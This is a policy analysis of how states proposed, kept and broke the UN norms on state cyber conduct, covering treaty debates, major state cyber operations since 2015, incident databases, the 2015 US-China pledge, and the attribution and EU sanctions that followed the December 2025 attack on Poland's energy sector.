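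Other proposals were less confrontational. South Africa suggested a norm on AI-powered cyber operations and attacks on AI systems. Kazakhstan wanted one on "zero trust", the practice of continuously checking every user and device instead of trusting those already inside a network. El Salvador wanted to protect ethical hackers, who break into systems to find flaws before criminals do.

The United Kingdom replied that many of the suggestions either fell outside the group's mandate or covered conduct that an existing norm already addressed. This is true of several suggestions. The checklist already recommends legal protection for the people El Salvador had in mind, and the norm on supply chains already covers hidden functions such as backdoors. A government with a reasonable idea can therefore usually get it into the guidance, which is politically easier than adding a new norm.

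The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international panel of former officials and specialists, proposed eight norms of its own in 2019. One would have protected the "public core" of the internet, meaning the routing and naming systems on which all users depend, and another the technical infrastructure of elections. Others dealt with tampering with products, hijacking people's devices and hacking by private groups. Lewis writes that the norms of a Dutch-funded commission, evidently this one, were "either marginal or redundant". But the 2021 experts named both the internet's essential technical infrastructure and electoral processes as examples of critical infrastructure, so governments did not treat these two subjects as marginal, whether or not the Commission deserves the credit.

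Lewis's own proposal would be harder to absorb in this way. He suggests that states agree not to place malware on one another's infrastructure in peacetime for later use. He presents this as a more explicit version of commitments states have already made under the UN Charter. The proposal adds to the infrastructure norm, which covers damage, because dormant malware does none.

The norm faces considerable difficulties, and Lewis concedes several of them. An attacker who has not prepared access in advance will find it harder to strike when war begins, and no state will give up surprise. Governments could also disagree about when peacetime ends. And because the same access can be used for spying, a state that discovered an intruder could not easily prove that the intruder had broken the norm. Lewis therefore proposes that states exchange information on their military doctrines and, in general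 terms, on the size and budgets of their cyber forces. He thinks discussion of such a norm can begin now.

He also proposes that states should not use their agencies or proxies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. This would extend the 2015 pledge between the United States and China, which the G20 leaders endorsed but which collapsed within months. An advantage of the proposal is that it would bring spying into the talks by addressing the kind that is hardest to defend.

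### A treaty, or the existing norms first

Individual proposals have failed because states disagree about whether they need a treaty. Russia has proposed a concept for a UN convention on international information security, with Belarus, Cuba, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela as co-sponsors. Pakistan, Iran and Zimbabwe also want binding rules. Gafoor called the dispute a "binary framing" and complained in December 2024 that delegations' positions on norms had barely changed while the threats changed quickly.

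Cuba put the case for a treaty most clearly at that session. It described voluntary norms as an intermediate step, limited because they are voluntary. A government can interpret a good-faith expectation to suit its politics, whereas a treaty would create obligations that states could follow up continuously. Russia had argued earlier that voluntary norms benefit the states with the most advanced capabilities. This argument has some merit. A strong state can answer a broken norm with sanctions or a cyber operation, while a weak one has little recourse except the law. The infrastructure norm also gives weak states less protection than it seems to, because it depends on legal rules whose application to cyberspace is disputed. A treaty could specify which operations are prohibited.

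However, many governments reject the contents of Russia's own proposal for reasons unrelated to its legal form. The proposal would recognise each state's right to govern its "national information space", and Lewis thinks it reflects a wish to restrict speech. He adds that the technology is still changing too fast for a treaty and that states could not verify compliance.

The states that want to implement the existing norms first include the United Kingdom, the EU's members, Japan, Canada and the United States. Several argue that the problem is compliance, because governments that ignore eleven norms they accepted would probably ignore a treaty as well. The EU argues more constructively that states will find the gaps as they try to carry out the norms, and can then decide whether a gap calls for training, a clearer understanding of the law or something new. If they negotiated first, they would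 be guessing where the gaps are. At the same session, recorded by Digital Watch, the British delegate added that the group's limited time was better spent helping states deliver what they had already agreed.

This position is weak because nobody has said how much implementation would be enough. Without a test, "implementation first" can postpone new rules indefinitely, which suits states content with their present freedom. Russia and Iran are also inconsistent, since they call the voluntary norms inadequate but opposed tools meant to help governments apply them. Russia did, however, submit a review of how its own legislation complies with the norms.

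Legal form may matter less than either side suggests. Lewis points to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among major states to refrain from irresponsible transfers of missile technology. It is not legally binding and has no inspectors, yet he counts very few breaches, because its members agreed about the danger and shared intelligence about it. The states in the cyber talks agree less about the danger, and the most capable of them often target one another. Neither a treaty nor a finished checklist would change that.

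The report that states adopted in July 2025 reflected both sides' positions. States repeated wording from 2022 that developing new norms and implementing the old ones "could take place in parallel", and recorded that they had discussed whether existing law has gaps and whether to consider further binding obligations. Kastelic notes that some governments, in their statements on adopting the report, said they expected the Global Mechanism to discuss a new legal regime, while others expected it to concentrate on the existing norms.

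## How well states kept the norms

Governments that oppose new cyber rules often argue that states do not follow the existing ones, but there is no official record to check this against. The UN has no cyber inspectors, so the evidence comes from victims, security companies, journalists and a few academic databases.

### What counts as a breach

Hacking a power station breaks the norm on critical infrastructure only if a state is responsible and the operation is unlawful on other grounds. Investigators can usually establish the damage and sometimes the culprit, but neither they nor governments often address whether the operation was lawful. Weber (2025) writes in *A Lack of Action in UN Cyber Discussions* that Western states have largely refused to apply international law to real incidents, in peace or in war.

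The academic databases do not fill this gap. The most detailed is the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by Heidelberg University. Its codebook (EuRepoC 2023) has categories for how directly a state was responsible, which areas of international law an operation touched, and whether the victim could lawfully have retaliated, but none for the UN norms. Anyone who wants a compliance rate for the eleven norms has to calculate it from data collected for other purposes.

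Secrecy distorts the data further. An operation enters a database only if somebody discovers it, judges who did it and publishes the finding, so noisy operations are overrepresented. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) says that EuRepoC probably undercounts Chinese operations because security firms often describe a single campaign against every organisation that uses a flawed product, and many break-ins then become one entry with no named victims. It adds that some Chinese groups may now use ransomware to make state espionage look like crime.

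The count also depends on which news sources researchers use. The University of Maryland's database relied on a list of selected outlets until 2025, when its compilers added a news-monitoring service that covers more than 65 languages. The American share of recorded events was 48.8% under the old method and 36.9% under the new one. In *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0*, Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn attribute the difference to better coverage because they see no sign of a real shift in attacks.

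Even a complete count of cyber attacks would not show whether the norms had any effect, because nobody can observe what states would have done without them. Attacks could increase because more governments have learned to hack, even if the norms restrained some of them, or decrease because defences improved. A count would also include cyber attacks that may have replaced something worse. In 2019 President Trump called off a military strike on Iran and, according to press reports cited in RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, authorised a cyber attack on Iranian intelligence instead.

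### Ten operations since 2015

All the operations in this table came to light after the UN experts agreed on the norms. They are among the best known, so the table overrepresents conspicuous and harmful operations.

| When | Target | Known harm | State named | Norm at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Three Ukrainian electricity distributors | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | Russia | Infrastructure (f) |
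| December 2016 | Transmission substation near Kyiv | About a fifth of the city's power for an hour | Russia | Infrastructure (f) |
| June 2017 | NotPetya: users of Ukrainian accounting software, then companies worldwide | Roughly $10 billion | Russia | Infrastructure (f), supply chains (i) |
| February 2022 | Viasat's satellite internet network | Tens of thousands of dead modems; 5,800 German wind turbines without remote monitoring | Russia | Infrastructure (f) |
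| Made public in 2023 | Volt Typhoon: US communications, energy, transport and water | No known disruption | China | Infrastructure (f), doubtful |
| April 2025 | Dam in Norway | Valve fully open for hours; no casualties | Russia, through a proxy | Territory (c), infrastructure (f) |
| June 2025 | Bank Sepah and the Nobitex exchange in Iran | Loss of bank data; over $90 million in cryptocurrency | Israel, unconfirmed | Infrastructure (f) |
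| December 2025 | Polish wind and solar sites, two heat and power plants, a manufacturer | Damaged controllers; one turbine briefly out of action; no loss of heat to customers | Russia | Infrastructure (f) |
| January 2026 | Electricity and air defence in Caracas | Local power cuts; cyber contribution unknown | United States, unconfirmed | Infrastructure (f), if unlawful |
| 2026 | Iranian communications and sensors | No public measure | United States, acknowledged | Infrastructure (f), if unlawful |

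On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms. That same day, intruders in the control-room systems of three Ukrainian power companies remotely opened circuit breakers and cut off the electricity. Rottinger and colleagues attribute the attack to Sandworm, Unit 74455 of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. A year later the same unit blacked out part of Kyiv with malware that could operate grid equipment by itself. Few operations fall more clearly within the wording of the infrastructure norm, because both targets served civilians and neither attack had an obvious military purpose.

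NotPetya shows how much the word "intentionally" matters. Sandworm hid the malware in an update to a tax and accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. It spread by itself and destroyed data, including at shipping, pharmaceutical and delivery companies far from Ukraine. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Russia may not have meant to hit a Danish shipping line, but it released code with no effective limit on where it could spread. The attack also plainly breached the supply-chain norm, at least in spirit, because it used a routine software update to deliver malware.

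The Viasat attack began about an hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Ukraine's armed forces used the network, so a lawyer could argue that it was a military target. It is harder to judge whether Russia took enough care to avoid harming the network's other users, including households across Europe and the operator of the German turbines. Later that year, according to RUSI, Sandworm timed another power cut to coincide with missile strikes.

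Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group that American agencies link to the Chinese government. In February 2024 those agencies reported that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years, and that its targets made little sense for espionage. They concluded that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis. China denies involvement. If the agencies are right, this is the most threatening operation in the table, but it probably breaks no norm because nobody has reported any damage.

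The Norwegian case depends on what "knowingly support" means. A group called Z-Pentest got into the controls of a dam at Lake Risevatnet and opened a water valve. In December 2025 the United States and its partners said that Z-Pentest had grown out of another "hacktivist" group with direct links to the GRU's Unit 74455. But according to Rottinger and colleagues, Z-Pentest's founders had left that group because they were unhappy with how much money the GRU was giving them. This is strong evidence that the state supported the earlier group, but weaker evidence that it supported Z-Pentest. Russia would have a harder time explaining why it let Z-Pentest operate from its territory.

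### Poland, December 2025

The attack on Poland is probably the clearest breach since the Ukrainian power cuts, because Poland and Russia were not at war. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the Polish national response team, describes coordinated attacks on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, and compares them to arson. The attackers damaged controllers at more than 30 wind and solar installations, which kept producing electricity but could no longer communicate with the grid operator. At a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers, they stole information over a long period and then tried to wipe the computers, but security software stopped them.

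Prime Minister Donald Tusk spoke in January of attacks on two heat and power plants, as ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* reports, and EuRepoC's review in February described the whole campaign as successfully thwarted. What happened at the smaller plant did not become public until August. The attackers had shut down its steam turbine and water treatment system, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The plant supplies heat to 50,000 people, and its staff restored operations before anyone lost heating. Although Poland was unusually willing to publish details, the most serious physical effect of a much-discussed attack was missing from the public record for more than seven months.

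Investigators also disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure overlapped heavily with that of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this group is believed to belong to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The security firms ESET and Dragos named Sandworm instead, with moderate confidence. The disagreement matters little for the norm, since both groups work for the Russian state.

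### Operations by Western states and their partners

There is less public evidence about Western operations. Most of the companies and agencies that publish detailed accounts of hacking are Western or work closely with Western governments, which probably explains part of the difference. Official secrecy explains some of the rest. The United States founded its Cyber Command in 2010 but, as RUSI notes, did not acknowledge an offensive operation until 2016, and Britain waited until 2018. Both chose to acknowledge operations against Islamic State, which few governments would defend.

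In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a group called Predatory Sparrow claimed to have destroyed data at Iran's Bank Sepah. It then took cryptocurrency from Nobitex, Iran's largest exchange, and sent it to addresses that nobody can open. SecurityWeek's *Predatory Sparrow Burns $90 Million on Iranian Crypto Exchange* puts the loss at more than $90 million. The group accused both institutions of helping Iran evade sanctions. An analyst at Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, told Fortune (2025) that others have repeatedly linked the group to Israeli operatives. That is far from proof that the Israeli government ordered the attacks. If it did, the attack on the bank raises the same question as many Russian operations, which is whether a service that civilians depend on becomes a fair target because it also helps the enemy's government.

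On 3 January 2026 American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. Trump said afterwards that the city's lights had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have". Unnamed officials told the New York Times that cyber attacks had cut the power and disrupted air defence radars, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. But photographs and videos show bullet holes, burning equipment and oil leaks at three substations. Specialists who studied the images for CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* concluded that this damage alone could account for the power cuts. A Venezuelan engineer with a team in the country said the cuts were local and lasted a couple of hours. The Pentagon has not confirmed that hackers caused the cuts.

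The United States was more open about its role when it and Israel attacked Iran later in 2026. General Dan Caine, its most senior officer, said that Cyber Command had been among the "first movers" and had disrupted Iranian communications and sensors (The Record, *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*). CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* cautions that the regime itself seems to have caused most of the wider loss of internet access in Iran.

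Air defence sensors are ordinary military targets, so in both Caracas and Iran the norm adds almost nothing to the question of whether the United States was entitled to use force. Governments that think it was entitled will see no breach of the norm, while others will consider the use of force itself a much more serious violation.

These cases do not make Western conduct equivalent to Russia's, because the table lists no Western counterpart to NotPetya and no confirmed Western attack on a civilian grid in peacetime. But it shows that Western states and their partners use cyber operations against infrastructure when they are fighting, and make little effort to explain how those operations fit the norms.

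### What the databases add

Individual cases cannot show how typical they are. The best source on operations between rival governments is probably the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, whose second version contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Its compilers explained in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that they counted operations instead of single intrusions, left out crime, and looked for a technical report to go with each news account. They included more American operations than earlier collections did, using public sources as they did for every other country. People working for the US government helped with the project, and the compilers admit they cannot remove the bias this introduces.

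Espionage made up 61% of the incidents and simple disruption 28%. More serious attacks that degraded a system made up 10.7%, or about 46 cases in 21 years. On the dataset's severity scale of one to ten, where ten means mass deaths, few incidents reached five or six, and none went higher.

The dataset shows no severe attacks in the fifteen years before the norms or the five years after them, so the norms should not be credited with their absence. The figures fit better with RUSI's explanation that cyber operations are hard to scale and control, that bombs are more reliable once a war has begun, and that an attacker who uses secret access is likely to lose it.

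EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* lists 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. The project's researchers explained on Lawfare, a law and security website, that they chose incidents partly for their political importance, for example because the victim's government responded with sanctions or indictments. This makes the totals an unreliable guide to trends. In March 2023 the project also began including all operations against critical infrastructure, whether or not a government was involved on either side. Bund, Rottinger and Zettl-Schabath (2025), in *Cyber Conflict Briefing*, say this change partly explains why the totals have been higher since.

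The last two full years are easier to compare because the rules stayed the same.

| EuRepoC's count | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations against targets in the EU | 211 | 179 |
| Targets hit in the EU | 357 | 388 |
| Operations against targets elsewhere | 583 | 480 |
| Operations against critical infrastructure in the EU | 115 | 87 |
| Average intensity in the EU | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Russian operations with a disruptive element | 55% | 69% |

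Most of these figures suggest a slightly calmer year. But they include attacks by criminals, who are not parties to the norms, and an attack on one supplier can now affect dozens of its customers. The last row, which worsened, is better evidence about the norms, because the infrastructure norm restricts disruption and Russia is the state that breaks it most visibly. However, many of the disruptive operations only flooded a website with traffic, which would rarely count as damage to infrastructure.

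The intensity scale also gives little weight to access that an intruder has not yet used. EuRepoC adds up points for stolen data, disruption, control of a system and physical effects, to a maximum of ten, and multiplies the total by 1.5 if the attack disrupted services that a whole society needs. Taking control of a system and doing nothing with it scores one point. A foreign military that could switch off a city's water but has not done so therefore ranks below a criminal who steals sensitive customer records. Maryland's database leaves out events without an observable effect, so it can miss dormant access entirely.

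START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, takes the narrowest approach, counting only incidents in which a cyber attack on critical infrastructure had physical or operational effects. It has collected 524 worldwide since 1992 (START 2023), or about 17 a year from all attackers, including criminals. Like the others, it uses only public information, so the true number is higher.

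### The US–China pledge as a test

The pledge that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made on 25 September 2015 comes closer to a test of whether states keep cyber norms than anything in the UN record. It covered one kind of conduct by two named governments, and a security company had been counting instances of that conduct for years. The test is imperfect because the pledge was bilateral and China agreed to it while the United States was reportedly preparing sanctions. No comparable threat backed the UN norms.

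FireEye, a company that tracked 72 groups it believed were based in China, recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). It had followed some 60 to 70 active groups in 2013. Between September 2015 and June 2016, it found 13 that broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. American security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China seemed to be keeping its word, in a story Fortune published as *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016).

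In his RUSI analysis, Lewis instead writes that the agreement collapsed after a few months, when Chinese companies and agencies went back to stealing trade secrets and the United States did not object. In 2016 he was more hopeful, telling The Hill (*China's anti-hacking pledge put to the test*) that the pledge would probably work, because China would not have accepted the G20 version unless it was serious.

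The dates fit a lull of a year or two followed by a gradual return better than they fit a collapse that early. FireEye's figures were still very low eight months after the pledge. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, found fairly little evidence of Chinese intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement. By September 2018, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations saw evidence that Beijing had adapted its methods after a downturn.

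Part of the disagreement is about what the pledge prohibited, since it left room for spying on national security grounds. Lewis explains that China counted building up its technological base as national security. American and Chinese officials may therefore disagree about whether copying a jet engine design is commercial theft or defence work. CNAS similarly says that ambiguous terms left a grey zone in which a breach is difficult to prove. Lewis may be counting intrusions as breaches that others put in that zone.

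The fall may also have had little to do with the pledge. It began in the middle of 2014, as CIO points out, more than a year before the two presidents met. There are several other explanations:

- Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under central control. He had his own reasons to stop officers from stealing secrets on the side.
- Exposure had made the old methods costly. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant named a Chinese army unit that had targeted 141 organisations, and in May 2014 the United States indicted five officers.
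- The work may have moved. Analysts quoted by The Hill believed that Beijing had transferred commercial spying from the army to its civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security. The Strategist, published by an Australian think tank, describes the ministry's operations as more selective, more sophisticated and easier to deny.
- Commercial theft may never have been a priority for China's leaders, a theory that MIT Technology Review reports. They would then have given up little.
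- The count may have been too low. The security blog emptywheel noted that companies often discover a break-in months or years later, so the most recent figures could still rise.

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) itself cites the military reforms, the exposure and the American pressure as factors in the decline. Late discovery could explain some of the drop in the final months, but hardly a steady decline over two years. The move to the civilian service is the most troubling explanation, because it would produce the same graph as real restraint.

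The pledge may still have contributed something. SecurityWeek reports that FireEye saw an even sharper drop in the run-up to the presidents' meeting, which suggests that Beijing adjusted its behaviour to the negotiations. China also made similar pledges to Britain in 2015, according to CFR, and to Australia in 2017. Most likely, China was already cutting back for domestic reasons, the threat of sanctions made it cut back faster, and the promise gave both leaders a respectable way to describe the result. The promise did not sustain that restraint once the pressure eased and China's interests changed.

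### The duties to act

Most of the norms are about what states should do, and compliance with these is easier to see because governments do not hide measures such as cyber security laws. In 2021 the first working group encouraged states to survey their own efforts to carry out the norms, and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, runs an online questionnaire for this. These voluntary surveys help show which ministry is in charge or which skills are missing, but they are a poor guide to whether a state attacks its neighbours.

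The EU has probably gone furthest. The Berlin think tank interface finds that EU members carry out the norms most reliably where legislation defines duties and gives somebody the power to enforce them. The main example is the NIS2 Directive, which requires each member state to have at least one computer emergency response team and to choose a team to coordinate the reporting of software flaws. Both requirements closely match the norms. But the EU was already legislating on network security before most of its members had heard of the norms, and fear of attacks and of disruption to the single market would have been reason enough to continue.

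In South-East Asia the norms themselves have had more visible influence, because the regional bloc, ASEAN, has turned them into a work plan. For each norm, ASEAN (2025) sets out steps for governments and training that might help. Under the norm on cooperation, for example, a state should decide which practices it regards as harmful, identify governments willing to work with it, and write a strategy for working with them. Without the UN list, ASEAN's members would have had to agree on their own headings first. The existence of the plan does not show how many members have taken the steps.

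Poland's response team acted on the duty to share information about flaws. It spent more than three months working out how the attackers had reached the smaller heating plant, and found that they had come in through a private mobile network on which a faulty configuration let any device communicate with any other. The team surveyed other organisations, found that the same fault was common in Poland, and published advice for everyone who uses such networks. By contrast, EuRepoC reports that only hackers linked to the Chinese state exploited two flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the flaws became public in 2025. A government that keeps a flaw secret for its spies is acting against the norm on disclosure.

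The record on crime is also mixed. In November 2025, in an operation involving 11 countries, police searched 11 locations in Germany, Greece and the Netherlands and took down 1,025 servers used by criminals. But Rottinger and colleagues judge that Russia offers cyber criminals a safe haven. States that already trusted one another cooperate as the norms suggest, but the norms have produced little cooperation between states that did not.

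### Did the norms change behaviour?

Some states have not kept the norms. Russia has repeatedly attacked civilian power supplies since 2015, and in 2025 it targeted those of a country with which it was at peace. Governments that accepted the norms have not stopped cybercrime gangs operating on their territory. The think tank interface argues that the norms are too unclear and too weakly enforced to prevent irresponsible conduct.

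Yet some of this evidence concerns espionage, dormant access or lawful attacks in wartime, none of which the norms cover. A critic can fairly say that norms with such gaps were not worth much, but that is a criticism of what states agreed to in 2015 more than of how they behaved afterwards.

A second view, which accounts for most of what is known, is that the norms restrained only what states did not want to do anyway. Governments adopted the protective measures that served their own security and continued the operations they valued. They have avoided catastrophic attacks, as they did before the norms existed, because such attacks are difficult, unpredictable and likely to provoke a war. China reduced commercial cyber theft when its leader had other reasons to tighten control over the army.

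This view is hard to disprove, since analysts mostly infer what a government wants from what it does. If a state holds back, supporters of the view can say that it never wanted to attack. A counter-example would be a government that prepared a useful operation and cancelled it because of the norms. No such case is public, although a government that had done this would have little reason to reveal the access it had given up. EuRepoC suggests that China may be holding back in Europe, because only four of the 34 operations attributed to China in 2025 had targets in the EU. But its researchers believe that they miss many Chinese operations, so the low count is weak evidence of restraint.

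Defenders of the norms argue that they need time. In early 2024 an American diplomat maintained that the norms were working despite continuing attacks (The Record, *Cyber norms serving their purpose despite ongoing attacks, says U.S. official*). On this view, a norm gives governments a shared standard, and repeated use of that standard gradually increases the consequences of a breach. Laws against theft also have an effect even though people still steal, but the comparison is limited because courts and police enforce those laws.

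The argument can be tested. If the standard is gaining strength, governments should cite it more often when someone breaks it and feel obliged to explain their own operations by reference to it. Civil society groups have long said that citing the standard in response to violations is essential. APC, an international network of digital rights organisations, reported from a 2021 discussion that norms do not work unless states call out violations and hold one another to account. ICT4Peace's *Disconnects in state cyber behaviour* makes the same case for the norm on infrastructure, which it describes as the most important of the eleven.

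The signs on the second point were poor in 2026. The American president and his top general spoke more openly about cyber operations than their predecessors had, but presented the operations as proof of skill. Neither they nor the officials who briefed the press explained why cutting off a city's electricity would have been consistent with a norm the United States had itself proposed. Greater openness could eventually help, because a government that admits to an operation can be asked to justify it. So far the slow effect is visible mainly in laws, response teams and training plans, where the norms asked governments to do things most already had reason to do.

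## Attribution and response after a breach

Governments can hold a state accountable for breaking a norm only if they believe it did. No UN body determines this for them, so each government makes its own *attribution*, which means establishing, and sometimes publicly stating, which state is responsible for an operation.

Attribution and response usually go through five stages. Technicians recover the malicious code and trace the servers the intruders used. Intelligence agencies add information from intercepted messages, informants and earlier cases, and judge which organisation was responsible. Ministers decide whether to name it in public. Diplomats ask other governments to join them. The last stage is the response, which can be a statement, an indictment, sanctions or an operation against the attacker's networks. A case can stop at any stage, and outsiders may never hear of it.

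### From a Polish heating plant to the FSB

The attack on Poland's energy sector of 29 December 2025 went through the whole process in 196 days, which is quick by European standards.

The technical work began at once. CERT Polska's rule for detecting the malware is dated 31 December, and its report was published a month later. The intruders had been inside the large heat and power plant since at least March 2025, according to the entry *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods.

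Investigators disagreed over whether the attacker was Static Tundra, a group linked to the FSB, or the GRU's Sandworm. The evidence for Static Tundra was traffic between the hijacked servers and Cisco routers that the attackers had used. ESET argued for Sandworm because one of the programs that wiped data resembled the group's earlier tools. CERT Polska thought this resemblance too slight to show whether Sandworm had taken part. A second wiping program did not help identify the attacker, because a large language model had probably written most of it and it had no distinctive features. Past behaviour favoured Sandworm, since nobody had publicly tied Static Tundra to a destructive attack before.

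CERT Polska's attribution went no further than "Static Tundra", a label for intrusions that share equipment and methods. Linking such a label to a government agency takes an intelligence judgement, and outsiders cannot see the reasoning behind it. European governments named the FSB, but none of their statements explains how they ruled out the GRU.

The EU, Britain and France together publicly accused Russia of malicious cyber activity on 13 July 2026. In EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, the EU, speaking for all 27 members, blamed the FSB's 16th Centre for sabotaging Polish heat and power plants and for spying on governments elsewhere. Britain made the same accusation about Poland in the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. The French foreign ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) describes spying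 on military email accounts, the embassy network in Moscow and a defence research institute. Germany and France said they would summon the Russian ambassadors, according to CyberScoop's *Europe strikes out against Russia’s Turla over espionage, ‘destructive attacks’* (2026). The United States joined 12 other countries in a separate warning that day about Russian hackers targeting routers.

It is hard to tell how many of these governments reached the conclusion themselves. NATO only "took note" of the EU and British statements. It was equally careful in May 2025, when Czechia accused a group linked to China's Ministry of State Security of hacking its foreign ministry. In NATO's *Statement of solidarity by the North Atlantic Council* (2025), the allies "recognise" that the Czech government had made this attribution. The EU's statement, reproduced in *Cyber* (2025) by Iceland's Ministry for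 Foreign Affairs, also reports what Czechia had determined. Supporting another government's attribution may be the only way a small country can take part, but it means that a long list of supporters can rest on one government's finding.

The sanctions did not closely match the accusation either. The EU and Britain both announced sanctions that day and said their lists included GRU officers. Neither announcement identified anyone on its list as an officer of the FSB, the service they had just blamed for the Polish attack. CERT Polska did not publish its analysis of the second heating plant until 8 August, nearly four weeks after the governments announced their attribution.

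### Which rule did they cite?

Most of the accusers mentioned the UN norms, but only in general terms. The table also uses the Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) and the NATO text in HSToday's *NATO’s North Atlantic Council Condems Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activities*.

| Who | Whom they blamed | Rule they cited |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The FSB's 16th Centre | The UN framework, its norms and international law |
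| France | Unit 61240 of the 16th Centre | The UN framework, "which Russia has endorsed" |
| Poland | Russia, relying on the EU statement | International law and the norms |
| NATO | Russia | "Agreed international norms" |
| United Kingdom | The FSB's 16th Centre | None |

Nobody cited the norm on critical infrastructure, although its wording describes the Polish case almost exactly. Poland came closest to a legal claim when it wrote of actions "violating international law", but did not say which law. Britain called the attack "reckless" and Russia's conduct "irresponsible" without mentioning any rule. France appealed to the UN framework in a statement mainly about espionage, which the eleven norms do not forbid.

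The vagueness probably has practical causes. Twenty-seven governments can agree on a general phrase more easily than on a legal argument, and a government that names a specific rule invites others to apply it to its own operations. But vague accusations do little to clarify what the norms prohibit. The EU had applied one norm more precisely in 2021, at least in substance, when it urged China to act against malicious activity from Chinese territory. The norm on territory calls for such action, and the EU did not have to prove that Beijing had ordered anything.

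Responses to cyber-attacks rely more on domestic law than on the UN norms. The EU bases its sanctions on its own legislation, which sets out the kinds of attack that count. The Council of the EU's *Sanctions against cyber-attacks* lists systems that the law protects, including critical infrastructure and government emergency response teams, both of which also appear in the UN norms. The EU can therefore punish much of the conduct that the norms discourage without having to show that anyone broke a norm.

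### What the sanctions achieve

The EU created this sanctions regime in May 2019. It covers attacks from outside the EU that have a significant impact, including attempted ones, and people who pay for or otherwise support them. Those listed cannot travel to the EU, their assets there are frozen, and nobody in the EU may give them money. After the July round, the lists held 27 people and 11 entities. The rounds in the Council of the EU's *Timeline* add up to the same totals once the last one is corrected.

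| Round | People | Entities | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 6 | 3 | Various attacks |
| October 2020 | 2 | 1 | The 2015 attack on the German parliament |
| June 2024 | 6 | 0 | Attacks on infrastructure and state functions |
| January 2025 | 3 | 0 | Attacks on Estonia in 2020 |
| March 2026 | 2 | 3 | Attacks on EU members and partners; includes Chinese and Iranian companies |
| July 2026 | 8 | 4 | Russian officers, criminals, hacktivists and companies |

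The EU announced sanctions on nine people in July, but *Cyber-Attacks Regime* (2026), from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, records only eight under the cyber rules. The EU presumably listed the ninth under its separate sanctions against Russian destabilisation.

The EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) calls the July package the EU's largest against cyber attacks and the first it adopted in parallel with Britain. The package is still small. Britain alone named 24 people and entities the same day, ten of them for their role in a Russian media company, and says it has sanctioned more than 3,400 targets over the war in Ukraine.

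One reason is that every EU listing needs the agreement of all 27 members. A government that wants a listing has to persuade the others, often without showing them its intelligence. This can cause long delays, as the German and Estonian cases show. In *Cyber sanctions*, a European Policy Centre brief, Lausberg (2026) suggests deciding by qualified majority or letting smaller coalitions go ahead. The Brussels Times reports in *8 non-EU countries align with EU cyber-sanctions* (2026) that Albania, Iceland and six other countries outside the EU joined the renewal of the regime in May.

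The evidence of effect is thin. In September 2025 RUSI brought together current and former officials, researchers and security companies to assess cyber sanctions against hostile states. They thought that the results depended on who the target was:

- Russian intelligence officers rarely suffer from a travel ban, and some have won praise at home for being listed.
- Iranian hackers have lost access to some Western technology and financial services.
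- North Korean thieves still steal cryptocurrency but find it harder to turn into money.
- Sanctions on individual Chinese hackers have done little, although the threat of wider economic measures helped to produce the 2015 pledge on commercial theft.
- Criminal gangs are the most exposed, because partners leave a gang that has become too notorious to deal with.

Nobody at the meeting had good figures, but several experts, who mostly work on sanctions, shared their impressions and said there was little sign that the EU's measures had caused significant financial disruption. That leaves sanctions weakest against the officers of a major power, who are also the most likely to break the infrastructure norm.

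Unlike EU sanctions, American indictments often set out when the accused acted, what equipment they used and how they worked. Britain finds it harder to use indictments this way, because its prosecutors need strong evidence to bring charges and there is little chance of arresting a foreign intelligence officer.

A counter-operation may hurt the attacker more, but if it stays secret, other governments learn nothing from it about the norm it was meant to defend. NATO said in July that it was ready to respond "at a time and in a manner of our choosing", in accordance with international law, but states dispute what the law of countermeasures allows.

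### The case against public accusations

Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov responded on 14 July that such accusations "are never substantiated and we never hear any evidence", according to AFP's *Russia slams 'baseless' EU accusations of cyber attacks* (2026). He added that Russia had learned to circumvent sanctions and would continue to do so. A year earlier, the foreign ministry had called attributions "a routine propaganda tool of Western capitals", according to TASS's *MFA denies NATO allegations of Russian meddling in EU elections*. Russia also presents itself as the side willing to talk. After an earlier British accusation, the ministry said it had repeatedly proposed consultations between the two countries' agencies, according to TASS's *UK’s accusations of Russia’s hostile actions ‘empty talk,’ diplomat says*.

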